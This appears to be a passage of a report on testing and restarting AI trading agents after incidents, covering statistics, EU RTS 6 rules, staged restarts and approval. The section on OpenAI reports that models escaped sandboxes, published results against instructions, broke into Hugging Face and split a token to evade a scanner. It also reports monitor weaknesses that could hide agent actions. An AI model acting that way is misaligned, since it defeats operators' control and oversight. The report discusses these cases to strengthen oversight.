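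They mainly examine what a "clean sheet" of failed attempts proves when testers want to know whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with several steps. In one example, the task has four steps, and the agent fails all ten tries at each. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the start, this record shows, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps the steps it has completed, the same 1% limit holds for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that no step is easier in real use than in the test.

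A trading agent with a lasting memory is closer to the second case. An unauthorized transfer may require a new address, a spending approval and a payment, and the agent could complete these steps on different days. Tests that start with an empty memory each time would understate this risk.

### Tuning until the tests pass

Developers rarely get a repair right the first time. They change the prompt and rerun the tests after each failure, which gives an agent that is still faulty another chance to pass by luck.

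Suppose a developer tries ten repairs, none of which works, and the agent still fails 2% of the time. Each repair has a 36% chance of passing 50 runs, so the chance that at least one passes is 99%. With 149 runs per repair, the chance falls to 40%, though the developer may think it is 5%. Requiring each repair to pass 262 runs would bring it down to 5%.

Continuing to test after a failure causes the same problem. If a tester restarts the count after each failure and stops at 149 clean runs in a row, an agent that fails 2% of the time will eventually pass, after about 965 runs on average. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues make the general point that a passing rule chosen after seeing the results needs its own calibration.

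Reusing the same scenarios is worse than these figures suggest, because the developer learns from them. After ten rounds, the prompt may contain a sentence for each scenario that once failed. The agent may then handle those scenarios perfectly but new ones no better than before. The usual remedy is to keep a second set of scenarios that the developer never sees, preferably written by someone else, and run it once at the end. If the agent fails and the developer finds out why, somebody has to write new scenarios, because the developer now knows the old ones.

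Even a well-designed test set only covers failures that someone thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next run will reveal a new kind of failure. It starts from an old statistical method, the Good–Turing estimator, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of runs. If 400 runs produced four kinds of failure that each occurred once, the chance of a new kind in the next run is about 1%.

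The simple estimate is unreliable if the tester keeps checking it and stops when it looks good, so Li, Hays and colleagues calculate an upper limit that remains valid whenever the tester stops. By one of their definitions, which suits a repaired agent well, a failure is new if the existing protections would not deal with it. They tried the method on records of coding agents. The method needs inputs drawn at random from real use, or a known relationship between the test inputs and real use, so it works better on a sample of the agent's past trading days than on invented scenarios.

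### Testing the controls

The risk gate and the kill switch are ordinary code, so repeating the same test hundreds of times adds little. The tester should instead look for cases the code might get wrong. If the gate blocks orders above $500, the tests should include orders of $499, $500 and $501, as well as an order with no price.

A cumulative limit can fail even when the gate checks every order. Suppose the daily limit is $2,000 and the agent has already bought $1,600 of shares. It then sends two $400 orders at once. If the gate checks both before adding either to the total, both pass and the agent has spent $2,400. Article 15 of RTS 6 requires firms to include every order in the calculation immediately. ESMA also expects firms to check the running total when an algorithm splits a large order into small ones, because a loop in the code can keep sending small orders that each look acceptable.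 The test with simultaneous orders needs repeating because timing varies from run to run.

The kill switch should be tested while the agent has open orders at a simulated exchange and is still sending new ones. The tester should trigger it from a login other than the agent's. The exchange's records should show that it rejected every new order, which open orders it cancelled, and how long this took. The test should include every type of order the agent uses, because some switches leave certain types open. Finally, the tester should restart the agent's process and check that the block is still in place.

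ESMA expects firms to test their pre-trade controls when they design them, after a major change to the algorithm that runs them, and after any event suggesting that the controls may not work as designed. An incident in which the risk gate passed a bad order is such an event, so the operator still needs to test the gate even if it has repaired the model's prompt.

### What EU rules require

EU law requires investment firms to do much of this testing. Articles 5 to 7 of RTS 6, as the European Commission adopted them, apply before a firm deploys or substantially updates a trading algorithm. They do not mention incidents or language models, but most repairs after an incident will count as a substantial update.

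Article 5 requires the firm to have a clear method for developing and testing its algorithms. The method must ensure that an algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, follows the law and the trading venue's rules, does not contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working in stressed markets. The firm must also record what each material change was, when it was made, who made it and who approved it.

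Article 6 requires conformance testing of the algorithm's communication with the exchange, or with the broker that provides direct access to it. The tests must show that the algorithm works as intended with the exchange's order-matching system and processes the exchange's data correctly. They don't assess the quality of its trading decisions, so an agent that trades badly can still pass.

Article 7 requires a separate environment for testing whether the algorithm behaves as intended, complies with the regulation and works under stress. The firm may use its own environment or one belonging to an exchange, a broker or a vendor, but remains fully responsible for the tests. The separation should also cover an AI agent's memory, because an agent that remembers its test trades may later treat them as real. Knight Capital's desk made a similar mistake with leftover test data in 2011.

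Under Article 10, firms must also stress-test the trading system, the pre-trade controls and the kill switch as part of an annual self-assessment. The European Commission set the load at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. The article doesn't specify whether the peak is per day or per second. If it is per day, a firm whose busiest day had 40,000 messages has to test 80,000, but a system that can handle that many in a day may fail if 8,000 of them arrive in one minute.

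An annual test may be eleven months old when an incident happens. The doubled load also tests capacity rather than judgment, so a language model that misreads a headline will do so at any volume. The stress test is still worth repeating after an incident that involved a flood of orders, with a load based on the flood if that was more than twice the previous peak.

Whether a repair requires new testing depends on whether it is a material change. ESMA's broad definition takes in anything that may affect behaviour, risk or compliance, and its briefing of February 2026 lists six types:

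| Type of change | ESMA's examples | A repair that would qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rules | How the algorithm sets price, timing or quantity | Rewriting the instruction on when to sell |
| Execution | Order types, splitting of orders, routing | Replacing market orders with limit orders |
| Scope | New instruments, venues or asset classes | Moving the agent to a more liquid market |
| Risk controls | Thresholds, kill-switch logic, alert triggers | Adding a 20% price check to the risk gate |
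| External dependencies | New providers or data feeds, changes in access | Switching to another model or price supplier |
| Adaptive capabilities | Retraining or modifying machine-learning components | Fine-tuning the model on the incident |

The repairs in the right-hand column apply ESMA's list to AI agents. ESMA does not mention prompts or memory files, but its general definition covers both because editing either can change what an agent buys.

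Switching to a newer model needs as much testing as any other repair. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured 15 models on twelve aspects of reliability, including whether they behave consistently and whether their errors stay within bounds. It found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Stronger models have come out since, but an operator can't assume that a model with better benchmark scores is more consistent.

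ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. This can happen quickly. AllPath, for example, revised its own trading rules 56 times in five weeks through its nightly review. Comparing each version with the previous one would miss the drift, because every step looks minor. The operator should compare the current version with the last one that passed the full test set, and retest after a set number of revisions even if none seems important.

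ESMA's briefing is non-binding, and firms don't have to explain why they depart from it. ESMA only calls it good practice to "consider retesting" after the changes it lists. RTS 6 is binding but lets firms choose their tests, and neither document specifies how many times to run an algorithm whose output varies. A firm could therefore run each test once and have results that look adequate but prove very little.

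### The limits of historical simulation

Testing a repaired trading agent on last year's market has a serious flaw if the agent is a language model, because the model's training data may include information about what happened that year.

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for the closing value of the S&P 500 on 8,488 trading days before October 2023, when its training data ends. With no other information, its answers were off by an average of 0.61% for those days and 16.87% for later ones. Giving the model the previous two closing values reduced the later error to 0.64%, since the index seldom moves far in a day. But the model then correctly predicted whether the index rose or fell only 54% of the time, compared with 81% for the earlier period.

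Telling a model to forget what happened after a given date doesn't work. Lopez-Lira and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether economic growth in each quarter exceeded 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before this artificial cut-off and 98.0% of the time for quarters after it. For the few quarters after its training data ended, it was right 40% of the time.

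Hiding names and dates is also unreliable. GPT-4o correctly identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018 from an earnings call transcript with the names, numbers, places and dates removed. A model's failure to recall a fact doesn't prove that it can't produce it, because another prompt might bring it out.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, measured the effect on trading results by running five published trading agents on GPT-4o with Nasdaq-100 stocks. They tested the agents on a period in 2021, which the model's training data covered, and one in late 2024, which it didn't. The market rose by almost the same amount in both, 13.8% and 13.4%, but in the later period the agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower. Their Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to risk, were 51% to 62% lower.

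Memory may not explain the whole drop. Developers often tune an agent on older prices, which would also make it do worse on new ones, and two periods are a small sample. In a second, more direct test of the cause, Li, Zeng and colleagues altered the inputs for ten well-known stocks by removing news, replacing prices or changing financial indicators. Between 69% and 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. Some may not have needed to change, but an agent that responds so little to its inputs is probably relying on something else. Three models, including GPT-4o, also scored between 85% and 93% on 2,000 questions about past prices and market events.

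*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) offers a statistical test of whether a model's apparent skill comes from memorized outcomes. The test doesn't remove the bias.

An operator who only wants to know whether a fault is gone can worry less about inflated profits, because training data about past prices doesn't help an agent obey a position limit. But that data can hide a fault. In a replay of the false $5 price, a model whose training data shows the stock trading near $50 that month may decline to sell because of that data. It might sell in live trading, where it has no such data. The incident usually happened after the original model's training ended, so that model's training data can't cover it. A newer replacement's might, which would make the replacement look like a successful repair.

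Tests can avoid the problem by using invented companies with computer-generated prices, or scenarios from after the training cut-off of every model in the test. Invented data suits tests of rules and controls, while real recent data is better for testing ordinary tasks.

Fine-tuning a model on past market data can make historical tests even more misleading. Li, Zeng and colleagues trained two small models on three years of news and prices for 30 large American companies, then tested them on six months from the same period. One model's accuracy rose from 52% to 72% and the other's from 55% to 77%. Their accuracy fell by about a fifth on data they had not seen. An operator who retrains an agent on the weeks around an incident and then tests it on those same weeks could see a similar improvement and return a worse agent to the market.

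Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

The other flaw of historical simulation is that simulated orders don't move markets. Suppose the agent wants to buy 10,000 shares and the last price was $20.00. A simple simulator fills the whole order at $20.00. In the real market, sellers might have offered 2,000 shares at $20.00, 3,000 at $20.05 and 5,000 at $20.20. The agent would have paid $20.115 on average, or $1,150 more in total than in the simulation, and its purchase would have left the price higher for its next order.

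A simulator that includes the recorded offers can reproduce this cost. It can't show how other traders would have responded, because the people and programs in the recording never saw the agent's order. Some might have raised their prices or withdrawn their offers. If the agent treats the higher price as a reason to buy more, its own purchases can lead it to keep buying, and this loop can't appear in recorded data.

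Simulators with artificial traders that react to orders can reveal such loops, but the results depend on how the traders are programmed. ESMA considers it good practice for firms to measure the impact of their orders during trading and update their controls accordingly, where feasible. Measuring that impact requires real orders, so an agent whose incident involved moving the price can pass every offline test and a period in shadow mode before anyone knows whether that fault is gone.

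## How is authority returned in stages?

Some faults appear only in live trading, so an operator can't finish testing an agent before it trades again. In a staged restart, the operator returns authority in steps, each with its own trading limits and conditions for moving up or back.

The table shows one possible plan for an agent that normally sends about 20 orders a day. The numbers are illustrative, since RTS 6 sets none.

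| Stage | What the agent can do | Moves up after | Moves back after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | See the account and market data | Five days of hourly statements that match the broker's records | A wrong holding, which ends its access |
| Shadow mode | Choose orders that the software records but doesn't send | 200 recorded orders, all within its instructions | An order outside its instructions |
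| Proposals | Suggest orders for a person to approve | 100 proposals that break no rule | A proposal that repeats the incident |
| Close-only mode | Reduce positions without asking | 20 reductions that reconcile the same day | A sale larger than the holding |
| Small live limits | Open positions up to low caps | 500 orders over at least two months | An order nobody can explain |
| Full authority | Trade within its normal limits | Not applicable | The same events as above |

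A person should decide on every move to a higher stage, but software can make most of the moves back, because an unnecessary move back usually results in only a few missed trades. How far the agent should go back depends on the fault. An agent that misstates its holdings should return to read-only access, whatever stage it had reached, but one that reads the account correctly and chooses a bad trade only needs to return to shadow mode. Moving an agent back also leaves its positions and working orders in the account, so the plan has to name someone to take them over.

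Different parts of an account can be at different stages. Infosys' *Agent Incident Response Playbook*, a consultancy's general guide to corporate AI agents, recommends turning an agent back on one segment at a time. A trading agent might be allowed to buy an index fund on its own but only to propose trades in the stock involved in the incident.

### Reading only

While the agent has only a read-only key, the operator's software can ask it every hour for its holdings and open orders and compare the answer with the broker's records. Any mismatch can reveal an outdated price feed, a wrong time zone or a memory file that still lists old positions.

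A week of read-only access tests the agent more thoroughly than a single round of questions, but only if the account changes during that week. Otherwise the agent can pass by repeating the previous day's answer. A person can make a small trade by hand and check that the agent's next statement includes it. Even if every statement is correct, the week doesn't show what the agent would do with the information.

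### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the agent works with live data that its model can't have seen in training, which avoids one of the main flaws of historical simulation. The operator also learns how often the agent would trade and in what size, and can use this to set the live limits.

In shadow mode, the software records the agent's orders without sending them, so they don't change the real account. An agent with a rule to buy 40 shares when it holds none would therefore order another 40 at every check. With a check every 15 minutes, that could produce 26 orders in a US trading day instead of one. To prevent this, the software has to keep a simulated account that includes the recorded orders, and estimate when and at what price each would have filled. Because the fills are simulated, shadow mode can't show how the agent handles real rejections and partial fills, or how its orders affect the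 price.

RustyBT's *Production Deployment Guide*, the manual for an open-source trading library, requires a strategy's live signals to match its backtest at least 95% of the time for seven days. Three mismatches stop the strategy. This test suits a strategy with fixed rules. For an AI agent, a better test is to count the orders that break its instructions, because a language model can give different answers to the same input, and a repaired agent should differ from the old one wherever the old one was wrong.

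An agent may also behave differently if it can tell that its orders aren't real. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent, Codex, to see how its new model Astra would behave. Astra received about half as many flags as an earlier model, Sol, for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour, but OpenAI lists the model's awareness of being evaluated as a limitation. In shadow mode, the replies to an agent's orders should therefore look like a real broker's. When the stage ends, the operator has to delete the notes the agent wrote about trades that never happened.

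### Proposals that a person approves

Once a person can approve the agent's proposals as real orders, the operator can see real fills and rejections at a pace that person controls. The approver's refusals also show which decisions the agent still gets wrong, especially if the approver gives a reason. If the approver changes a quantity before approving, the log should keep the original quantity, because otherwise the correction will hide a fault. This stage can't show how the agent behaves when nobody is checking its orders.

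A firm in the EU can't use human approval to avoid the rules on algorithmic trading. ESMA explains that even with approval, an algorithm has still chosen the order's timing, price or quantity. The activity falls outside the rules only if the agent just points out an opportunity and no algorithm helps execute the trade.

Approvers get tired when they have too many proposals to review. If an agent makes 20 proposals a day and 1% of them are wrong, the approver sees a bad one about once a week. At 30 seconds each, the reviews take ten minutes a day, so the approver has time to read every proposal. An agent that proposes two orders a minute would require 780 decisions in a trading day, and the approver would soon be approving orders without reading them.

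Requiring approval only for larger or unusual orders reduces approvers' workload. The firm can also make approval take some effort. For soft blocks, which are warnings a trader may override, ESMA recommends requiring an active step, such as entering the order again. Similarly, an approver could be required to type the number of shares before seeing the agent's figure.

The operator can measure the approver's fatigue by planting proposals known to be wrong, which the software must block even if the approver accepts them. If the approver catches 14 of 20 planted proposals, roughly 30% of the agent's own bad proposals may be getting through.

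Even a careful approver can miss a pattern when proposals arrive one at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a scanner blocked a model's attempt to use an access token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when the program ran. OpenAI argues that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. In a trading account, five $500 purchases of oil company shares add up to a $2,500 bet on oil. The approval screen should show what the account will hold after the trade and what the agent has already bought that day.

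### Close-only mode

Close-only mode lets the operator see how the agent trades unattended at relatively low risk, because the existing holdings limit what it can do. If the account holds 1,300 shares worth $20 each, the agent can sell at most $26,000 of stock. The operator can check whether the agent handles partial fills and whether its records still match the broker's. This stage doesn't test the agent's purchases, and it can't test anything if the account is empty.

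Reducing a position can increase the account's risk. Suppose an account holds $100,000 of shares and has sold $100,000 of index futures as a hedge. Buying back the futures counts as closing a position, so a simple close-only control allows it, but this leaves the shares unprotected if the market falls. The control has to treat the shares and their hedge as one position, or the agent must be unable to trade the hedge.

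### Small live limits

Article 8 of RTS 6, as adopted by the European Commission, requires investment firms in the EU to set limits in four areas before they deploy a trading algorithm.

| Limit under Article 8 | Possible setting for a restart |
|---|---|
| Number of financial instruments | Two |
| Price, value and number of orders | Within 2% of the last price, $500 each, 20 a day |
| Strategy positions | $2,000 in total |
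| Number of trading venues | One |

Article 8 sets no amounts, minimum duration or conditions for raising the limits. The regulation's introduction calls for "cautious limits" and more intensive monitoring, even for an algorithm that has already worked on another venue. It is debatable whether Article 8 applies to a repaired algorithm. It mentions only deployment, while Article 5 covers "deployment or substantial update". But the stated aim is to make sure that an algorithm performs as expected in live trading, which matters just as much after a repair.

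Article 8 also doesn't mention losses. Article 15 separately requires market and credit risk limits that reflect, among other things, how long the firm has been trading with algorithms and how much it relies on outside vendors. A firm that rents its model from a supplier therefore has a reason to set these limits low.

The risk gate or the broker should enforce the limits. RustyBT's sample code for a first live week instead reduces positions to 10% of their normal size inside the strategy, so a fault in the strategy could also remove the reduction.

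This stage shows whether the agent can open positions unattended and what its trades actually cost, but not how larger orders would affect the price. Raising a limit also needs care. Most moves to a higher stage involve new risk-control thresholds or new instruments, and ESMA lists both among the changes that may call for retesting.

Full authority means trading within normal limits, which can differ from the limits before the incident. If the agent could trade 30 instruments and used only six, the operator has no reason to give back the other 24. Faults that depend on large orders may not appear until this stage, so the alerts and the automatic returns to earlier stages have to stay in place.

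### How limits bound the damage

If a faulty agent keeps buying, the unwanted position can't exceed

$$E = r \times s \times t$$

where $r$ is the highest number of orders per minute, $s$ is the highest value of an order and $t$ is the number of minutes until the trading stops. Two orders a minute of $5,000 each, for ten minutes, give at most $100,000. Sixty orders a minute of $50,000 each give $30 million in the same ten minutes. Knight Capital built up $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in about 45 minutes, or roughly $150 million a minute.

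The time $t$ runs from the first bad order until no further order can fill, so it includes noticing the problem, deciding what to do, blocking the agent and cancelling its working orders. Article 16 of the European Commission's RTS 6, in the version published by the UK government, requires alerts within five seconds of an event but only requires firms to act on them "as soon as possible". At $3 million a minute, a four-minute response can add as much as $12 million. RustyBT suggests checking a strategy every two hours on its first live day. If no automatic alert went off, the agent with the lower limits could buy $1.2 million of shares between two checks.

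A cap on the total position works even if nobody is watching. With a cap of $20,000 and orders of $5,000, the risk gate blocks the fifth purchase, however long the fault continues. An operator who can afford to lose $2,000 and wants to allow for a 20% fall in price should cap the position at $10,000. This calculation doesn't work for short positions, which can lose more than their original value, so a restarted agent shouldn't be able to open them.

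An agent can also lose money without building up a large position. Suppose it makes two $5,000 trades a minute in the same stock, alternating between buying and selling. It never holds more than $5,000, but over a trading day of six and a half hours it trades $3.9 million. If each trade costs 0.05%, the agent loses $1,950. A limit on the number of orders would catch this, but a position cap would not.

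### What a short live trial can miss

If a fault occurs independently in a share $p$ of orders, the chance that it appears at least once in $n$ orders is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a stage of 500 orders, this gives:

| How often the fault occurs | Chance that it appears |
|---|---|
| Once in 100 orders | 99% |
| Once in 1,000 orders | 39% |
| Once in 10,000 orders | 5% |

The trial will very likely expose a common fault but miss a rare one. The agent would need to place about 30,000 orders for a 95% chance that the rarest fault in the table appears, by the same calculation as for offline tests. At 20 orders a day, that takes about six years. The fault would occur about three times on average over that period, so the operator should set the agent's final limits low enough to survive it.

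A fault that occurs only under particular conditions can't appear in a trial that lacks them. If the agent mishandles stock splits, 500 orders in companies that don't split their shares won't reveal it. A stage with a $500 limit won't reveal a fault that only affects orders above $5,000. Reviewers can also miss a bad order that does appear. If they notice half of the bad orders, the chance of catching the rarest fault falls from about 5% to 2.5%.

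### Release by time or by evidence

RustyBT's plan for new strategies is mostly a timetable of 14 days of simulated trading, seven days in shadow mode, and then a week each at 10%, 35%, 65% and 100% of normal size. A timetable is easy to follow and hard to dispute, which helps when people are impatient to earn back a loss. It also gives the agent time to trade through calendar events, such as the end of a month.

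But a timed stage can end with too few trades to test the strategy. RustyBT also has conditions such as stable operation and no critical incidents, but it sets no minimum number of orders, so a strategy that trades three times a week could reach full size after only nine real orders.

Its performance condition is also hard to use. Performance in the first live week has to be within 30% of expectations. A strategy with an expected return of 10% a year and annual volatility of 10%, which just meets RustyBT's minimum for return relative to risk, has an expected weekly return of about 0.19%, but chance typically moves the result by about 1.4 percentage points. If "performance" means the week's return and returns follow a normal distribution, a sound strategy would pass about 3% of the time. Profits over a few weeks are very weak evidence of whether a repair worked, so it is better to count errors.

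Release by evidence requires the agent to handle a set number of orders and a list of situations, such as a partial fill, a rejected order, a lost connection and a day when the market falls by 2%. If the incident followed a false price, the list should include a large price move. Some situations may not occur for months, so staff can disconnect the agent deliberately and simulate situations they can't arrange, as long as they record where each piece of evidence came from. The agent shouldn't know the target number of orders, because it might trade more to reach it.

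The sensible rule requires both a minimum time and a minimum amount of evidence. A new model, prompt or data feed should restart the count for anything it may affect, because the earlier orders came from a different agent. The permission should also expire, so that if the agent has placed only 20 orders after three months, someone decides again whether it needs to trade at all.

### The software circuit breaker

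Some software restores access automatically with a circuit breaker, a control that stops a program from contacting a service that keeps failing. As with an electrical circuit breaker, a "closed" breaker lets requests through and an "open" one blocks them. The breaker opens after a set number of failures. After a pause of perhaps a minute, it becomes "half-open" and admits a few trial requests. It closes if they all succeed, but if one fails, it opens again and the wait restarts.

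A circuit breaker that restores access after a few successful trials works well for a price feed, because a failed request does little harm and the result is clear within seconds. It is a poor way to restore trading authority. Bad orders can execute without errors, so a breaker that counts accepted orders as successes will let the agent keep making them. A few trials also prove little. If 10% of the agent's decisions are wrong, there is a 73% chance that three trial decisions will all be right.

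RustyBT uses the same term for loss limits and similar controls that stop trading, but people have to reset them, and only after they have found and fixed the cause, the team agrees, and the market has returned to normal. RTS 6 also rules out an automatic return for its throttle on repeated executions. An operator can still use a half-open breaker for the agent's data services. When the data comes back, the agent should return to the stage it was in before.

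### When to restart, and the cost of waiting

The middle of a trading session is a good time to return live authority, when the market is busy, the responsible people are at their desks and several hours remain to watch the agent. The first and last minutes of the session, a futures expiry or a scheduled interest-rate decision are worse times, because prices can move quickly for reasons unrelated to the agent. Restarting while the market is closed has another drawback at CME, because the exchange's kill switch doesn't cancel orders then. The operator also has to clear stale orders before the restart.

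Starting in quiet hours makes the first day safer but less informative. An agent that has traded only between 11:00 and 14:00 hasn't shown how it trades at the opening, so extending its hours should count as a move to a higher stage.

Keeping the agent stopped can be expensive. Suppose it managed the hedge for $100,000 of shares that typically move 2% a day. Without the hedge, the account typically gains or loses about $2,000 in a day and about $4,500 over five days, since daily moves partly cancel out. Market makers also have agreements with trading venues to keep posting prices, and ESMA points out that EU law requires them to have systems that can fulfil those agreements at all times. A market maker whose agent is off has to find another way to quote, or find out whether its agreement excuses the interruption.

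These costs justify arranging a substitute for the agent, but only sometimes justify restarting it. Article 14 of RTS 6 requires plans for a "timely resumption" of trading where appropriate, but also for managing orders and positions by other means. If a person or a fixed rule can maintain the hedge, the operator has time to test the repair. If not, the operator could restrict the agent to trading the hedging instrument, up to the value of the shares. Close-only mode wouldn't be enough, because the agent will sometimes need to increase the hedge.

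### How OpenAI restored access to a long-running model

AI laboratories have faced a similar problem with agents that don't trade. In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model built to work on its own for very long periods. In one evaluation, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions were to publish them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and published the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it, so the publication, like an executed trade, could not be undone.

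OpenAI paused access after similar incidents. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions during long runs, and gave users a better view of its actions. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. If the monitor pauses a session, the user examines it and can resume it if the alarm was false.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. It acknowledged that a replay doesn't always repeat the original action. OpenAI's post doesn't give a catch rate or the number of runs.

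One of the missed actions was a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine. It did no harm because it timed out. For a trading agent, it is safer to rate such a near miss by the harm it could have done. A $1 million order that fails only because the market is closed should still move the agent back to an earlier stage.

OpenAI used evidence to decide when to restore access, then began with limited internal use. On 20 July, it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. It had deliberately made the first safeguards conservative, then adjusted them to cause fewer unnecessary interruptions.

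The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Forkast, a model under evaluation used its tools to break in. A trading firm could leave a similar gap by tightly limiting the live agent while a test copy still has a working key. After the break-in, OpenAI paused research-cluster runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each workload separately before letting it resume.

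In August, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* (Gonzales, 2026). Forkast reported that some lower-risk work had resumed while the largest run was still on hold.

OpenAI imposed a further pause in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. It gave the models less access than they had before, barring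 them from the internet during training.

Outside reviewers have since given a reason for caution about clean records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. A trading firm that counts weeks without an alert should regularly send a harmless forbidden order through the live controls to check that it still triggers an alert.

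## Who should approve the return of authority?

Each step up in a staged restart requires a reauthorization, the recorded decision by a responsible person to return some or all of the agent's trading authority. Choosing that person is difficult because the people who understand the agent best often gain the most from an early restart, while those with little to gain may not understand the repair well enough to judge it.

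### What each candidate knows and gains

| Candidate | Knows most about | Stake in a quick restart |
|---|---|---|
| Trader or strategy owner | What the agent was meant to do | Profits, and often a bonus |
| Engineers | The fault and the repair | Relief from pressure, and credit for the repair |
| Risk staff | The account's exposure and limits | Little to gain, and blame for a repeat |
| Compliance staff | The law and the exchange's rules | Little to gain, and blame for a breach |
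| Senior management | The firm's finances and obligations | Revenue, and fewer questions from clients |
| Broker or clearing firm | The client's orders, positions and credit | Fees, but it may have to cover the client's losses |
| Exchange | The effect of the orders on its market | Fees, but disorderly trading drives customers away |

After a serious incident, a regulator can take the decision away from all of them. China's regulator did so when it banned Everbright from most trading on its own account.

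A rough calculation shows how much these stakes matter. Let $G$ be what a person gains by restarting now instead of waiting, and $L$ what that person loses if the fault recurs. Restarting now looks worthwhile to them if the probability $p$ of a recurrence satisfies

$$p < \frac{G}{L}$$

Suppose an agent earns $10,000 a day, and five more days of testing would expose any remaining fault, which would otherwise cost the firm $2 million. The firm gains $50,000 by restarting now, so it should restart only if the probability of a fault is below 2.5%. A trader who receives 10% of the profit and can lose at most a $50,000 bonus gains $5,000 by restarting now, and so would restart at any probability below 10%. A risk officer with no share of the profit gains nothing from an early restart and would always prefer to wait. Few people are this calculating, but a trader's approval and a risk officer's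 refusal both deserve some scepticism.

ESMA has a useful test of independence, although it wrote the test for staff who monitor algorithms in real time. An independent risk function doesn't report to the trader, takes no direct part in the trader's work, and has the powers, tools and procedures to challenge the trader. By this test, the head of a trading desk isn't independent of the desk's traders. An IT department doesn't qualify either, because ESMA doesn't consider it equipped to challenge them.

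Independent staff also need to understand what they are approving. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. It found that compliance staff at some firms knew too little about algorithmic trading to challenge it properly, while those at others questioned developers closely about how an algorithm would behave in the market.

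In the EU, compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. ESMA concludes that a firm must be able to explain how AI affects its algorithms' decisions. When a firm is considering restarting an agent, replays of the incident are a better basis for this explanation than the agent's own account of what it did.

### What European rules require

Article 11 of RTS 6, as the European Commission adopted it, comes close to naming an approver because it requires a person chosen by senior management to review any material change to a firm's live trading systems before the firm makes it. Bigger changes require deeper reviews. The firm must also tell the traders in charge of the algorithm, the compliance function and the risk function about any change in how its systems work. The article gives none of them a veto and doesn't require the reviewer to be independent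 of the developers or the trading desk.

Article 11 governs changes and doesn't mention restarts, but it covers most restarts indirectly because most repairs are material changes. If a firm decides that an alarm was false and switches the agent back on with the same code, model and limits, arguably nothing has changed, so Article 11 doesn't require a review. If the firm is wrong about the alarm, it will have returned an unrepaired agent to the market.

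Article 9 requires the firm's risk management function to write a yearly validation report on the firm's algorithms, approval framework and business continuity plans. Internal audit, if the firm has one, checks the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must then correct any deficiencies. This yearly review can improve how a firm approves restarts, but it doesn't require anyone to approve a particular restart, and an agent could stop and start a dozen times between two reports. RTS 6 does require a person to re-enable the system after the throttle on repeated executions, described earlier, disables it.

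In a non-binding briefing, ESMA expects firms to have written procedures for what to do after a throttle or block is triggered, and to involve risk and compliance staff in any change to a hard limit. It says traders shouldn't override a hard limit, even with someone else's consent, until the limit has been thoroughly reviewed. A trader who wants to return authority to the agent with a higher hard limit should therefore involve risk and compliance staff, not just get a colleague's consent.

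The UK has its own version of RTS 6, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, and the FCA's review describes how firms apply it. Several departments often had to approve an algorithm before the firm deployed it. Some firms required a senior manager to approve every change, even minor ones, and some also looked for changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor. At the weaker firms, the list of algorithms didn't always name the people who could operate them, and the board sometimes received no information about deployments. According to *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA used attestations, or formal confirmations from a firm, with two of the ten firms. The review covers new and changed algorithms but not restarts after an incident.

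If an agent revises its own rules as often as AllPath did, a senior manager who has to approve every change would tire, just as an approver of individual trades does. It makes more sense to reserve senior approval for increases in the agent's authority.

### When a supplier runs part of the agent

According to ESMA, an investment firm that uses another company's algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with MiFID II and RTS 6. The contract can assign tasks such as testing, monitoring and record-keeping to the supplier, but it can't transfer accountability. The contract should also let the firm monitor, suspend or terminate the trading without the supplier's consent or help.

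ESMA's guidance on outsourcing doesn't mention restarting, but a supplier that could switch the agent back on without the firm's approval would defeat the firm's power to suspend it. A supplier's report that it has repaired a model is evidence for the firm's own approver to consider, but it doesn't authorize a restart.

The approver also needs to see how the supplier tested the repair. ESMA expects firms to have access to suppliers' test documents and records, but the FCA found that some firms had a weak understanding of how their third-party algorithms were developed. A firm that rents a general-purpose language model may get even less information, so it should run its own regression tests after the repair.

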